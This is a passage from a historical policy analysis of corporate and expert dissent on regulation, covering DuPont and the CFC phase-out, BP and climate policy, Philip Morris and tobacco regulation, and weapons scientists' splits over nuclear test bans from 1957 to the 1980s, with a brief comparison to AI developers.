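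In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required developed countries to halve their consumption of CFCs by the end of the century. This was more than DuPont had asked for. In early March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, rejected a request from three senators to honour the 1975 promise, and told them the science did not justify dramatic reductions. Less than two weeks later, an international panel of scientists reported that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere too. DuPont announced on 24 March that it would phase out CFCs entirely. Governments agreed to a full phase-out in 1990 and brought the deadline forward in 1992.

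Environmental groups had wanted deeper cuts in 1987, but European governments were a bigger obstacle than DuPont. The groups' complaints about DuPont were about its substitutes for CFCs. HCFCs still damaged the ozone layer, though less than CFCs did. HFCs did not, but some were powerful greenhouse gases, and governments did not agree to cut them until 2016. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth objected that DuPont was using an environmental treaty to sell a second generation of harmful chemicals. In this case, the company's help seems to have influenced what replaced CFCs more than how quickly they were phased out.

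DuPont's change of position plausibly gave supporters of the treaty leverage, because American negotiators could press Europe for cuts without fighting their own largest producer. But some officials in the Reagan administration still resisted a strong treaty after the industry had accepted limits, and the scientific evidence was improving meanwhile. The split was also mostly between American and European producers, since much of the American industry moved with DuPont.

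### BP and climate policy, from 1997

The Global Climate Coalition was an American lobby group of oil, coal, car and manufacturing companies that opposed mandatory limits on greenhouse gases. BP had left the group by May 1997. That month its chief executive, John Browne, said in a speech at Stanford University that companies should begin to act on climate change before the science was certain. BP was the first major oil company to take this position. It later promised to cut emissions from its own operations to ten per cent below 1990 levels, and reported in 2002 that it had done so.

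The cuts cost BP little, because much of the saving came from burning and leaking less gas. The company could also expect a better reputation, easier recruitment and a hearing from European governments that were going to regulate anyway. It favoured emissions trading, in which companies buy and sell permits to pollute, over less flexible rules. Some environmental groups worked with BP on an internal trading scheme. Others thought BP was promoting a lenient form of regulation and pointed out that most of its investment still went into oil and gas.

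BP's defection did not lead to American restraint. Two months after Browne's speech, the Senate voted unanimously against a treaty that exempted developing countries. Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997, but President Clinton never submitted it for ratification and President Bush rejected it in 2001. Campaigners helped to break up the lobbying coalition, and Shell, Ford and other companies followed BP out of it. But by the time it disbanded in 2002, its members had largely got what they wanted.

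BP's support for carbon pricing weakened gradually. In 2007 it helped found the US Climate Action Partnership, an alliance of companies and environmental groups that called for national emissions trading. It left in February 2010, while a bill was stalled in the Senate. In 2018 it gave about $13 million to the campaign against a carbon fee in Washington State, saying that it supported a price on carbon but objected to the fee's design. But in 2021 it supported an emissions trading law in the same state.

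BP also changed its investment plans. In 2020 it promised to reduce its oil and gas production by 40 per cent by 2030. It lowered the target to 25 per cent in 2023, after energy prices rose, and abandoned it in 2025 under pressure from investors over its weak share price. No law required the reduction, so BP could reverse it without anyone's permission.

### Philip Morris and tobacco regulation, 2000 to 2009

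In the 1990s Philip Morris and its competitors together fought the Food and Drug Administration's claim of authority over cigarettes. The Supreme Court ruled in March 2000 that Congress had given the agency no such power. By then Philip Morris had begun to suggest that it could accept some federal regulation, and by 2001 it was supporting legislation to authorize it. Its main rivals, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, remained opposed.

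Philip Morris made about half of the cigarettes sold in the United States. The bill's advertising limits would make it harder for smaller brands to catch up with Marlboro, and its requirement for official review would slow the arrival of new products. Rivals called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", a complaint that fits the theory of raising rivals' costs. Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone studied the company's internal documents and concluded in 2005 that it also hoped regulation would restore its legitimacy and improve its position in lawsuits.

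The bill took most of a decade to pass. The Senate approved a version in 2004, but it was dropped in negotiations with the House. The House passed another in 2008 by 326 votes to 102, but the Bush administration opposed it. President Obama signed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in June 2009, after the Senate approved it 79 to 17. Philip Morris held the same basic position throughout, so its support can't by itself explain why the bill passed in 2009 and not earlier. The election of a sympathetic president and a more Democratic Congress better explains the timing. The company's support may still have attracted some Republican votes and made the bill possible.

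The company's involvement divided the campaigners. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids negotiated with it and regarded the law as a major advance because the FDA could at last regulate the content and marketing of cigarettes. Some public health specialists thought the law conceded too much. It allowed only Congress to ban cigarettes or eliminate nicotine from them. It banned sweet and fruity flavours but left menthol, by far the most commercially important flavour, for the FDA to consider later. Seven former federal health secretaries protested against the menthol exemption in 2008, and a network of African American anti-smoking groups withdrew its support for the bill.

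R.J. Reynolds, Lorillard and several smaller companies sued over the marketing restrictions within months of the law's passage, but Philip Morris did not join them. By 2015, it was suing the FDA alongside R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard over whether companies needed approval to change product labels. Its parent company, Altria, later opposed the agency's proposal to ban menthol cigarettes. Philip Morris had accepted federal regulation in principle for many years, but it opposed some uses of the powers it had helped to create.

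### What the three defections reveal about durability

None of the three companies clearly passed every test of durability.

| Company | Stricter proposal | Change in finances | Change in political climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont | Accepted a full phase-out of CFCs, but only after new scientific evidence | Little tested, since CFCs were a small part of its sales | Little tested, since the treaty soon bound its competitors |
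| BP | Mixed, with opposition to one state carbon price and support for another | Failed, since it cut back its plans under investor pressure | Weakened as national climate legislation stalled |
| Philip Morris | Failed on menthol | Little tested before 2009 | Passed, with support lasting from Bush to Obama |

DuPont's record is the most encouraging for campaigners, but DuPont was unusual in being able to replace the product it gave up with one it could sell to the same customers at a higher price. BP had no substitute that earned as much as oil, and Philip Morris had nothing comparable to cigarettes. The nuclear weapons laboratories had a partial substitute in 1963 in underground testing, which a comprehensive ban would have removed. An AI developer would have no obvious substitute if a law stopped it from training new models.

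We can't tell from three cases how often dissent lasts. These cases are famous because the companies were large and their changes of position were surprising. A firm that supported a rule for six months and then went quiet would be much harder to find. We also can't tell what each company would have done under different leaders. Browne resigned in 2007, and several of BP's retreats followed under his successors.

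These cases show that a company's position can be useful even if it is temporary. DuPont had to maintain its position for about a year, between its announcement and the Montreal Protocol, and Philip Morris had to maintain its own for most of a decade before the statute passed. After that, the companies were legally bound whether or not they still approved. In 1995 some House Republicans proposed repealing or delaying the CFC phase-out, but by then producers had invested in substitutes and had a commercial reason to want it to continue. BP's retreats mattered more because the United States had never enacted the national limits that the company once supported.

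## Archival evidence: weapons scientists and the test ban, 1957 to 1963

Declassified records on the test ban include notes of White House meetings, technical reports and memoranda that officials wrote for their own files. They show what advice presidents received in private. But the note-takers had their own opinions, and a record that a scientist advised the president does not prove that the advice changed the president's mind. The printed Senate hearings of 1963 also contain testimony that weapons scientists gave under their own names.

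### The promise of a "clean" bomb

By 1957 radioactive fallout had turned nuclear testing into a political problem. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, code-named Bravo, had exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, almost twice what the testers expected, and its fallout had reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In 1956 the Democratic candidate for president, Adlai Stevenson, campaigned for a halt to testing. According to Burr and Montford, President Eisenhower was also interested in a halt but was reluctant to oppose the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, wanted testing to continue and played down the danger from fallout.

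On 24 June 1957, while American diplomats at disarmament talks in London were proposing a temporary suspension of tests, Strauss brought three physicists to the White House. They were Ernest Lawrence, Edward Teller and Mark Mills, who led theoretical work at Livermore. A newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists reported their claim that they already knew how to make a hydrogen bomb with 95 per cent less fallout and could remove nearly all the rest with further development. A test ban would have stopped them from completing that development. Two days later Eisenhower told reporters to expect "an absolutely clean bomb" within a few years.

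The laboratories already had reason to doubt the case for clean bombs. Herbert York, the director of Livermore, calculated that a clean bomb would weigh three to five times as much as a standard one, according to the notes for chapter nineteen of *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, Gregg Herken's history of the physicists. Two clean designs, one from each laboratory, weighed six tons and more than eight tons, far too heavy for the missiles then planned. Even a bomb that used no fission would have made the earth, air and water around it radioactive. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, had warned that a cleaner bomb would also be weaker, but Strauss ignored him.

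Eisenhower later recalled that he had agreed to see the three physicists at the request of the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC, so Strauss did not bring about the visit alone. But Strauss had unusual influence over what the president heard. In the *Memorandum for Files of Lewis L. Strauss* (1957), dated 9 August, he recorded that Eisenhower did not want to make decisions about the next Pacific tests or the disarmament talks without hearing Strauss's view. Strauss may have overstated his own importance, but Eisenhower did call him in that afternoon.

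### The new science advisers

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The shock led Eisenhower to appoint James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as his science adviser and to create the President's Science Advisory Committee.

Isidor Rabi, a Columbia University physicist who had served on an earlier advisory committee, challenged Strauss before the new arrangements were in place. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957), Rabi told Eisenhower on 29 October, with Strauss in the room, that accepting Teller's and Lawrence's views had been "a great mistake".

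Rabi's reasons were military. His committee believed that the warheads on future Soviet long-range missiles would have a flaw that would make them go off too early and with little force if the United States exploded a nuclear weapon within a few miles of them as they came in. The Soviet Union seemed certain to discover the flaw if it continued testing, so Rabi wanted the government to consider stopping all tests at once. He said further tests would give the United States better weapons, but the Soviet Union would catch up.

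Strauss questioned the committee's assumptions, and Eisenhower worried about how to explain such a sudden reversal to the public and to allies. Rabi then said his committee was asking the government only to study a halt. The meeting changed no policy, but Eisenhower asked that the scientists on each side meet and try to agree. Strauss could no longer present Teller and Lawrence as speaking for the physicists who knew about weapons.

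The disagreement was secret, so it was not yet a split in the sense used here. Campaigners could not quote Rabi, even though he could influence Eisenhower.

### Bethe's panel

In January 1958 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles complained to the National Security Council that testing was damaging America's reputation abroad. Killian offered a technical study, and the administration put Hans Bethe, a Cornell physicist who had led the theoretical work at wartime Los Alamos, in charge of it. Of the panel's 11 members, York and Harold Brown came from Livermore, Carson Mark and Roderick Spence from Los Alamos, and most of the others were military officers or officials. The panel had to work out how a ban would affect American and Soviet weapons, and whether the United States could detect cheating.

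Jacobson and Stein (1966) report in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* that, in Bethe's view, most of the panel at first doubted that a ban would bring much advantage. The members came to believe that continued testing would help the Soviet Union narrow the American lead. Jacobson and Stein interviewed Eisenhower, Bethe, Teller and others but did not cite the interviews, so readers cannot tell which details depend on a participant's memory.

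The panel's report of 27 March, since declassified, predicted that by the end of 1958 the United States would be ahead in nearly all weight classes of weapon, although its smallest, lightest and cleanest designs could still be improved. The report found that monitoring stations, inspections and overflights could catch most cheating, but that small underground tests would be hard to detect. General Herbert Loper, one of the Pentagon's representatives, strongly dissented. When Bethe presented the findings to the National Security Council, only Dulles asked questions. Bethe remembered most of the others listening "in stony silence".

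Dulles had expected the Soviet Union to stop testing unilaterally and wanted the United States to do so first. Strauss and Donald Quarles of the Defense Department objected that the tests planned for that summer were too important to lose. Bethe and the science advisers agreed with them about those tests. On 31 March the Soviet Union, which had just finished a long test series, announced its halt. Dulles conceded that the Soviets had scored a "certain propaganda victory".

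The science advisers then met in Puerto Rico and recommended a halt after the summer tests. Bethe said decades later that they had considered an earlier halt hopeless because the AEC and the Pentagon would never have accepted it, so their official advice partly reflected what they thought they could get.

### The argument becomes public

Senator Hubert Humphrey brought the disagreement into the open through hearings held by his subcommittee on disarmament in the spring of 1958. American policy still tied a test ban to a halt in producing material for nuclear weapons. Humphrey wanted a test ban on its own because it would be much easier to police.

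An AEC official, Spofford English, told the subcommittee that a production halt would require between 3,000 and 3,500 inspectors in the Soviet Union. Estimates for a test ban were far lower. Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's former disarmament adviser, thought 11 or 12 monitoring stations on Soviet territory would be enough. The geochemist Harrison Brown suggested ten, and the physicist Jay Orear suggested 25. All three men proved too optimistic about detecting underground explosions.

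Strauss and another AEC commissioner, the chemist Willard Libby, defended the link. They argued that producing nuclear weapons was more dangerous to peace than testing them, and that knowledge from further tests would mostly help the defending side in a war. Bethe testified on 17 April and repeated the case his panel had made in secret. Teller argued for testing in *Life* magazine and in a book he wrote with the physicist Albert Latter. He and Libby also argued that critics greatly exaggerated the danger from fallout, according to TIME's *The Atom*.

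People with access to the secret evidence now disagreed in public, so supporters of a ban could cite Bethe and opponents could cite Teller. Jacobson and Stein think Humphrey's side probably had the better of the public argument, but the Soviet halt in testing did more to change American policy.

### The Geneva experts and the moratorium

On 28 April, Eisenhower wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposing that experts from both sides study how to monitor a test ban. The State Department drafted and sent the letter without consulting the AEC or the Defense Department. Dulles had thought the Soviets were extremely unlikely to accept, and he expected a propaganda advantage either way. Khrushchev accepted on 9 May, which surprised most American officials.

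Dulles was thinking mainly about foreign opinion. In a State Department (1958) memorandum, he reported that his disarmament advisers saw the issue of testing as a key to correcting America's image as a militaristic nation. When Strauss objected to a halt, Dulles asked whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States".

The Conference of Experts opened in Geneva on 1 July 1958, with scientists from four Western and four communist countries. Brown was one of the two Americans who did the basic work on the monitoring system it recommended. The experts concluded that about 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and identify 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when a suspicious tremor justified an inspection.

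Lawrence, who had joined Teller at the White House the year before, was one of the American delegates. His willingness to accept a ban surprised Bethe. He fell ill at Geneva and died that August, so nobody can know whether he would have kept this view.

Teller had not changed his mind. At a meeting in Washington on 13 August, he argued that a country could muffle the signal from an underground test, but Carson Mark of Los Alamos disagreed. Teller also wanted John McCone, who had just succeeded Strauss at the AEC, to lobby the president. McCone wanted to avoid a confrontation, so he asked Strauss to go in his place. According to Strauss's note, Eisenhower told him that the AEC's position "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future".

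On 22 August, fourteen months after the clean-bomb meeting, Eisenhower announced that the United States would stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. Strauss and Teller had both tried to prevent this decision. Negotiations on a permanent ban began on 31 October, after all three countries had rushed through a last set of tests.

### The dispute over hiding underground tests

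Underground explosions shake the ground much as earthquakes do, and a distant seismic station may not be able to tell them apart. A treaty therefore had to allow inspectors to visit some suspicious sites. The more unidentified tremors there were, the more visits the United States would want, but the Soviet Union regarded inspectors as spies.

Air Force analysts concluded from the American underground tests of autumn 1958, the Hardtack II series, that tests were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had believed, and that many more earthquakes resembled small explosions. The science advisers announced the new findings in January 1959. Soviet negotiators refused to reopen the technical questions, and Dulles foresaw that they would regard the American change of position as "a breach of faith".

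The findings were partly wrong, because the analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists challenged the figures, and some Air Force scientists also had doubts, but the work was so secret that several years passed before anyone found the mistake. Scientists who favoured a ban had been honest in helping to publicise evidence against their own position, but doing so hurt their cause.

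Teller's method of hiding tests, which experts call "decoupling", was more speculative. A bomb exploded inside a large underground cavity would shake the surrounding rock less and send a weaker signal to distant stations. In September 1958 Teller suggested that this might reduce the signal to a third or a tenth. If he was right, a fairly large test could look like a small one or escape notice.

Supporters of a ban had trouble disproving the decoupling theory while a moratorium prevented nuclear experiments. In December 1961, after the moratorium collapsed, the AEC exploded a five-kiloton device in a salt bed in New Mexico, in a test known as Gnome. Stations as far away as Sweden and Japan detected it, and many people took this as proof that decoupling would not work. But the device had been packed tightly in salt rather than placed in a large cavity, as decoupling required, so the test did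 not settle the question. Gnome also exposed a problem for supporters, because American scientists using only the data from distant stations would have placed the explosion 80 miles below the surface instead of 1,200 feet and searched in the wrong area.

According to Jacobson and Stein, the United States had still not fired a decoupled nuclear shot by September 1965. By then, the theory of decoupling had been influencing policy for seven years. Treaty supporters had to show that they could detect cheating by any plausible method an opponent proposed.

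In January 1959 McCone, the head of the AEC, proposed banning tests in the atmosphere instead of a complete ban, and allowing them underground until governments solved the detection problem. Dulles called the plan politically impossible because the United States would take the blame if the talks failed. Eisenhower offered something similar that April, and Khrushchev rejected it. The 1963 treaty nevertheless resembled McCone's proposal more than the complete ban that most supporters wanted.

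By the spring of 1960, negotiators had nearly agreed on a ban that would exempt small underground tests but suspend them temporarily under a moratorium. Then the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the chance for an agreement was lost. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 and in October exploded a 58-megaton bomb, the largest ever.

Bethe turned against a test ban for a time. In January 1962 he told an audience in Ithaca that it was "no longer a desirable goal to pursue", although he thought both sides had little left to learn from testing. His earlier case for a ban had relied on preserving an American lead, and he believed that Soviet laboratories had worked at full speed throughout the moratorium. Kennedy resumed atmospheric tests in April 1962, persuaded in part by the argument that the Senate would be unlikely to approve a treaty if the Soviet Union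 had tested and the United States had not.

### Who testified in 1963

Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed on the limited test ban in July 1963. It still needed a two-thirds majority in the Senate. The Foreign Relations Committee held hearings on the treaty from 12 to 27 August. A more hostile body, the Armed Services Committee's Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee, had been holding hearings on test ban proposals since May.

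Teller testified against the treaty before both. He argued that the United States needed tests in the atmosphere to learn more about the effects of nuclear explosions. He also wanted more tests to prove that existing weapons worked and more research on defences against missiles.

John Foster, Livermore's director, was more restrained. He testified that the treaty appeared "disadvantageous" to him "from purely technical-military considerations" (printed hearings, quoted in Jacobson and Stein). This left open the possibility that political benefits would outweigh the military disadvantages.

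Bradbury supported the treaty. He said he spoke for himself and most of his staff at Los Alamos, though nobody seems to have checked this with a vote. He acknowledged that the treaty carried risks, but thought a vigorous programme of underground testing would keep them small. Los Alamos had generally been more sympathetic to a test ban than Livermore during the negotiations. The laboratories' founding rivalry may have contributed to this, but the testimony does not show that it did.

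Harold Brown's testimony was the most awkward for the treaty's opponents. He had worked at Livermore from 1952 to 1961, had directed it before Foster, and now ran research and engineering at the Defense Department. Senators therefore heard Livermore's current director call the treaty a military disadvantage and his predecessor support it. Like the administration's other civilian witnesses, Brown accepted that the treaty had risks but thought the benefits outweighed them. Jacobson and Stein suggest that his new job had influenced him. He had to choose between competing military programmes every day and could not assume, as many Livermore scientists did, that cost was unimportant in defence.

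York, Livermore's first director, also supported the treaty. In a 1964 article, he and Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, argued that both superpowers were gaining military power while losing security, and that more technology could not solve the problem. Bethe had returned to supporting a ban. Rabi was also in favour, and Libby, who had defended testing in 1958, was too, though with less enthusiasm.

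The split was therefore partly between laboratories and partly between people who had worked at the same one. Foster and Bradbury still worked at the laboratories, while Teller, Brown and York were former directors of Livermore who disagreed with one another.

### The safeguards and the vote

Many senators gave more weight to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who led the armed services, than to any physicist. In April 1963 the Chiefs had argued that the United States needed to test "in all environments" to keep its superiority. They later endorsed the limited treaty, but only if the government adopted safeguards. Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, indicated that he would probably have opposed it if the United States had not already signed.

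During the Senate debate Kennedy gave the two party leaders a set of written assurances. Four met the military's main demands:

- The government would continue underground testing "vigorously and diligently".
- It would stay ready to resume tests in the atmosphere, and would do so at once if the Soviet Union violated the treaty.
- It would improve its ability to detect foreign tests as necessary.
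- It would keep strong weapons laboratories and continue to develop weapons.

In October the AEC asked Congress to authorise $17.9 million of construction at the laboratories and the Nevada test site. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *AEC Supplemental Authorizing Legislation, Fiscal Year 1964* (1963) printed the request with the correspondence on the safeguards. Livermore, where opposition to the treaty was strongest, would receive almost $8.8 million, nearly half the total. Sandia would receive $4.8 million and Los Alamos $3.7 million, and the rest was for the test site. The request shows how little the treaty threatened the laboratories as institutions. It does not show that anyone bought Livermore's cooperation, since the treaty had already passed and many Livermore employees worked in trailers and wartime barracks.

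The Foreign Relations Committee recommended the treaty by 16 votes to one. The Preparedness Subcommittee warned of "serious, and perhaps formidable" military and technical disadvantages, and four of its seven members later voted against it. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September.

### Whether the split gave leverage

The 1958 moratorium is the stronger case for leverage. Dulles wanted a halt, and Bethe's panel gave him a technical answer to the AEC's claim that a halt would endanger the country. Eisenhower had deferred to Strauss in 1957, but in 1958 he overruled the AEC after hearing from scientists who disagreed with it. Overruling it would probably have been much harder if York, Brown and the Los Alamos members had all joined Loper in dissenting.

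By then the advice had changed, but the Soviet Union had also launched Sputnik and stopped testing, and foreign criticism had grown. Because much of the argument took place in secret, the supporters who made most use of the split were officials rather than campaigners. The split probably gave them leverage over the moratorium, but the records cannot show that Eisenhower would have refused a moratorium without the split.

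The 1963 case easily meets the first two parts of the test, because the administration used scientists who supported the treaty and the Senate approved it. The last part is harder to meet because the vote was 80 to 19. The treaty needed 66 votes, so 15 supporters would have had to switch sides to defeat it. Kennedy feared that enough Southern Democrats might join Republicans to block the treaty, and he lobbied hard, but his fear before the vote is weak evidence that the result was close.

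A united front of laboratory directors could have done the treaty more damage through the Joint Chiefs, whose opposition, according to Burr and Montford, would have doomed it. The Chiefs' safeguards depended on the laboratories staying effective with underground tests alone. If Bradbury had joined Foster and testified that this was impossible, the Chiefs might have found it difficult to endorse the treaty, and many senators would have had a reason to follow them. This is plausible, but no known document shows a Chief or a senator making a decision because of Bradbury's testimony.

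Other influences explain some features of the treaty better. Fallout protest, including Linus Pauling's petition of scientists, helps explain why the treaty banned the tests that spread the most fallout. Lawrence Wittner's history of the disarmament movement, *Resisting the Bomb* (1997), gives popular pressure much of the credit for the treaty. Burr and Montford also think that years of campaigning helped bring it about. Jacobson and Stein, however, observe that the negotiations aroused little public interest except at a few dramatic moments. These views are compatible if people disliked fallout but did not follow the diplomacy, because a politician could gain support by ending fallout even if the public knew little about control posts.

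The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both governments more interested in an agreement, but Khrushchev continued to reject a limited ban until the late spring of 1963. After Kennedy's conciliatory speech at American University in June, the two sides agreed to new talks in Moscow, where they concluded the treaty within weeks. The United States had suggested a limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and its scientists were divided throughout. The change in Soviet terms, not the split among American scientists, can therefore explain why the treaty came in 1963.

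Soviet terms also blocked a complete ban. The United States at first wanted about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory and later considered eight to ten sufficient. Kennedy was willing to consider as few as five, but Khrushchev offered two or three. Even if Khrushchev had accepted the administration's comprehensive treaty, Jacobson and Stein seriously doubt that the Senate would have approved it. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had held frequent hearings for several years on how hard it was to police underground tests. The split among scientists helped opponents of restraint, who could cite Teller and needed only a little over a third of the Senate to block a treaty.

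### The price of influence

In *Redefining Science* (2016), the historian Paul Rubinson argues that scientists gained influence over nuclear policy by accepting deterrence, the idea that the United States needed nuclear weapons to prevent an attack. They could advise the government on how to manage the arms race, but it was unlikely to listen to a scientist who rejected nuclear weapons.

The records from these years mostly support him. Rabi recommended considering a halt in order to preserve a Soviet weakness, and Bethe's panel compared the two sides' arsenals without considering whether the weapons were moral. Bradbury supported the treaty because his laboratory could continue its work. Pauling, the most outspoken critic of testing among American scientists, had no comparable position in government. He testified for the treaty in 1963 and won the Nobel Peace Prize on the day it took effect.

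Accepting deterrence also made scientists' support for restraint less dependable. If the best reason for a ban is to preserve a lead, that reason disappears once the lead is lost, as Bethe's change of mind in 1962 shows. But these scientists also held other views. In 1950 Bethe had signed a public statement urging the United States to promise never to use hydrogen bombs first. He may have used military arguments in 1958 because he believed them, because officials would listen to them, or both.

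### Testing underground

The AEC exploded a nuclear device under the Nevada desert on the day the Foreign Relations Committee opened its hearings. On 13 September, during the Senate debate, it exploded two more, one reportedly with the force of a million tons of TNT. These tests made Kennedy's promise to the military credible.

France and China refused to sign the treaty and tested in the atmosphere for years afterwards. Its preamble committed the three nuclear powers that signed to seek an end to all tests. That autumn the eight non-aligned members of the disarmament committee in Geneva wanted the United Nations to press for a ban on all tests, with inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union would accept only a vaguer instruction to keep working towards the aims in the preamble. When Jacobson and Stein finished their book three years later, the two governments had held no further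 serious negotiations on underground tests.

With less fallout, the public had less reason to care about testing. Bradbury's support in 1963 had depended on underground tests remaining legal, so it is not evidence of how he or his staff would respond to a treaty that banned them.

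## Testimony and technical reports: laboratory dissent over the comprehensive ban and the freeze, 1977 to 1999

The weapons laboratories kept testing warheads underground until 1992. Supporters of a comprehensive ban faced the objection that American warheads might one day stop working if nobody could test them. This objection had mattered less in the arguments over fallout.

From the late 1970s, weapons scientists argued over the comprehensive ban and the freeze in letters, magazine articles, unclassified reports and testimony to Congress. They signed these documents, so it is clear who held which view. But they were trying to persuade their readers, and they had to leave out the classified data behind their conclusions.

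### Whether warheads can last without tests

Modern American warheads generally explode in two stages. In the first, called the primary, chemical explosives crush a hollow plutonium shell, or "pit", until a fission chain reaction begins. Just before this happens, a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen, flows into the pit. The fission heats the gas until it fuses, and the fusion releases neutrons that cause more fission. The primary's energy then sets off the second stage. *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing*, by the physicist Frank von Hippel (2019), identifies the primary as the part whose reliability causes the most concern.

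Engineers can check most of a warhead without a nuclear explosion by taking samples from the stockpile, looking for corrosion, firing the detonators and testing the electronics. But before 1992, they could test a whole warhead only by exploding one.

The government also has to rebuild warheads as they age, and exact copies are hard to make because suppliers close, materials change, and new safety rules forbid some chemicals. Much of the dispute was about whether a rebuilt warhead would still work if it differed slightly from the tested version.

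The laboratories also tested to develop new warheads, add safety features and study how weapons would survive a nuclear attack. A scientist could therefore believe that the existing warheads would last and still oppose a ban.

Outsiders could argue with some authority about whether a ban was verifiable, because seismologists study earthquakes using public data. But judging the weapons' reliability required secret designs and test results, so a senator who doubted the laboratories' claims about it needed a weapons scientist to contradict them.

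### The advice to President Carter in 1978

Carter took office in 1977 determined to complete a comprehensive ban, and his diplomats were soon negotiating with the Soviet Union and Britain. In the summer of 1978 his energy secretary, James Schlesinger, brought Harold Agnew, the director of Los Alamos, and Roger Batzel, the director of Livermore, to see him. Both argued against the treaty. DeWitt (1983), a Livermore physicist who supported a ban, blamed this visit for halting progress when agreement seemed very near. Agnew was happy to take responsibility. "We influenced Carter with facts," he told an interviewer in 1981.

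In August three other scientists wrote to Carter with the opposite advice. Norris Bradbury had directed Los Alamos until 1970, Carson Mark had led its theoretical division for 26 years, and Richard Garwin had been a consultant there since 1950. They wrote that inspection and repair could keep the existing weapons working if nobody tried to improve them. They added that it had been "rare to the point of non-existence" for a problem found by inspection to require a nuclear test.

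In 1963 Bradbury had supported a treaty that let his laboratory keep testing. He now thought the stockpile could survive a complete ban, although he and his colleagues did not claim that new weapons could be developed under one. Batzel disagreed publicly in September, stating that the credibility of the American deterrent "cannot be assured for long without nuclear testing".

Carter did not get a treaty. Agnew had some reason to exaggerate his influence, and his boast suited DeWitt's argument that the laboratories were a powerful lobby. The negotiations in fact continued until 1980. The military also opposed a permanent ban, Carter gave priority to a treaty limiting long-range missiles, and relations with the Soviet Union collapsed after it invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. President Reagan formally abandoned the negotiations in July 1982.

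The split gave supporters of the ban no leverage, because the decision went against them. They were also at a disadvantage in reaching Carter. A cabinet secretary had brought two serving directors to the White House to speak to him in person, whereas the dissenters, two retired men and a consultant, wrote afterwards.

### Hugh DeWitt's argument with Livermore

DeWitt had worked at Livermore for 26 years when *Physics Today* published his case for a comprehensive ban in August 1983. He studied the theory of hot, dense gases and did not design bombs. He could describe the laboratory from the inside, but his argument about reliability depended mainly on the letter by Bradbury, Mark and Garwin.

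DeWitt argued that the laboratories were not neutral advisers. An Energy Department general had recently told a friendly congressional subcommittee to think of itself as the board of a corporation with 35,000 employees and a "product line" of warheads. The general also wanted more underground tests. DeWitt thought such an organisation would resist a treaty that ended much of its work.

DeWitt cited the seismologists Lynn Sykes and Jack Evernden on verification. They believed existing instruments could identify Soviet explosions in rock down to one or two kilotons. Livermore's treaty specialist, Milo Nordyke, replied that a ten-kiloton explosion in a large cavity might look like one of 0.2 kilotons. DeWitt suspected that the laboratories welcomed this argument because it distracted people from the question of reliability.

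His most original point was that the laboratories had created the reliability problem themselves. They had designed warheads to be light and efficient, with little thought for how anyone would rebuild them decades later, because they had never seriously expected testing to end. He was confident that they could produce sturdier designs quickly if they had to. But in 1983 the laboratories would have wanted to test any new design before a ban took effect, which was a weakness in his remedy.

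The opposing article, printed alongside DeWitt's, defended testing as a check on the experts. It argued that the people who judged whether old weapons still worked were also designing new ones, and that tests regularly showed them where their calculations were wrong. Without those corrections, confidence in their judgement would "justifiably erode" even if they all stayed at the laboratory. Joseph Landauer of Livermore had also argued, in a 1980 report, that the Soviet Union's heavier and possibly simpler bombs might be easier to rebuild than American ones, so a ban could harm the American stockpile more than the Soviet one.

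DeWitt admitted that this would be ironic, and proposed that Congress appoint a committee of scientists, including some from outside the laboratories, to study how to rebuild warheads under a ban. His colleague Ray Kidder had already tried something similar in February 1982, when he asked a scientific committee at the University of California, which managed both laboratories, to settle the reliability question as a technical matter. The university refused after months of prodding.

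### Scientists and the freeze resolution

Because the proposed freeze covered testing, the reliability argument applied to it too. But weapons scientists did not lead the campaign. Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst, wrote its founding proposal in 1980, and local activists, churches and doctors spread it. Scientists mainly argued on technical grounds that both sides could verify a halt, warned about the effects of nuclear war, and lent the campaign their reputations. Hans Bethe, who had led the panel on the test ban in 1958, argued for the freeze in newspapers, while Edward Teller campaigned against it.

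In August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202, in favour of an alternative that Reagan supported. That autumn voters approved the freeze in most of the states where it was on the ballot, and the Democrats gained 26 seats in the House. On 4 May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, but opponents had weakened it with amendments, and it did not bind the president. Later that month the House voted for money to develop the MX, a new long-range missile, and in October the Senate blocked the freeze by 58 votes to 40.

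The election explains the change in the House better than any scientist's testimony does. Well-known dissenters such as Bethe had left full-time weapons work decades earlier, and DeWitt's article appeared three months after the vote. Campaigners used the disagreement among scientists, but there is little sign that the House would have voted differently if no one then working at the laboratories had spoken out.

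### Manufacturers and businessmen

None of the major arms manufacturers appears to have endorsed the freeze. Rockwell International, for example, was building the B-1 bomber and ran the Rocky Flats plant, which made plutonium pits. Supporting the freeze would have meant asking the government to cancel Rockwell's contracts. Its competitors would have lost theirs too, so Rockwell would have gained no customers from them.

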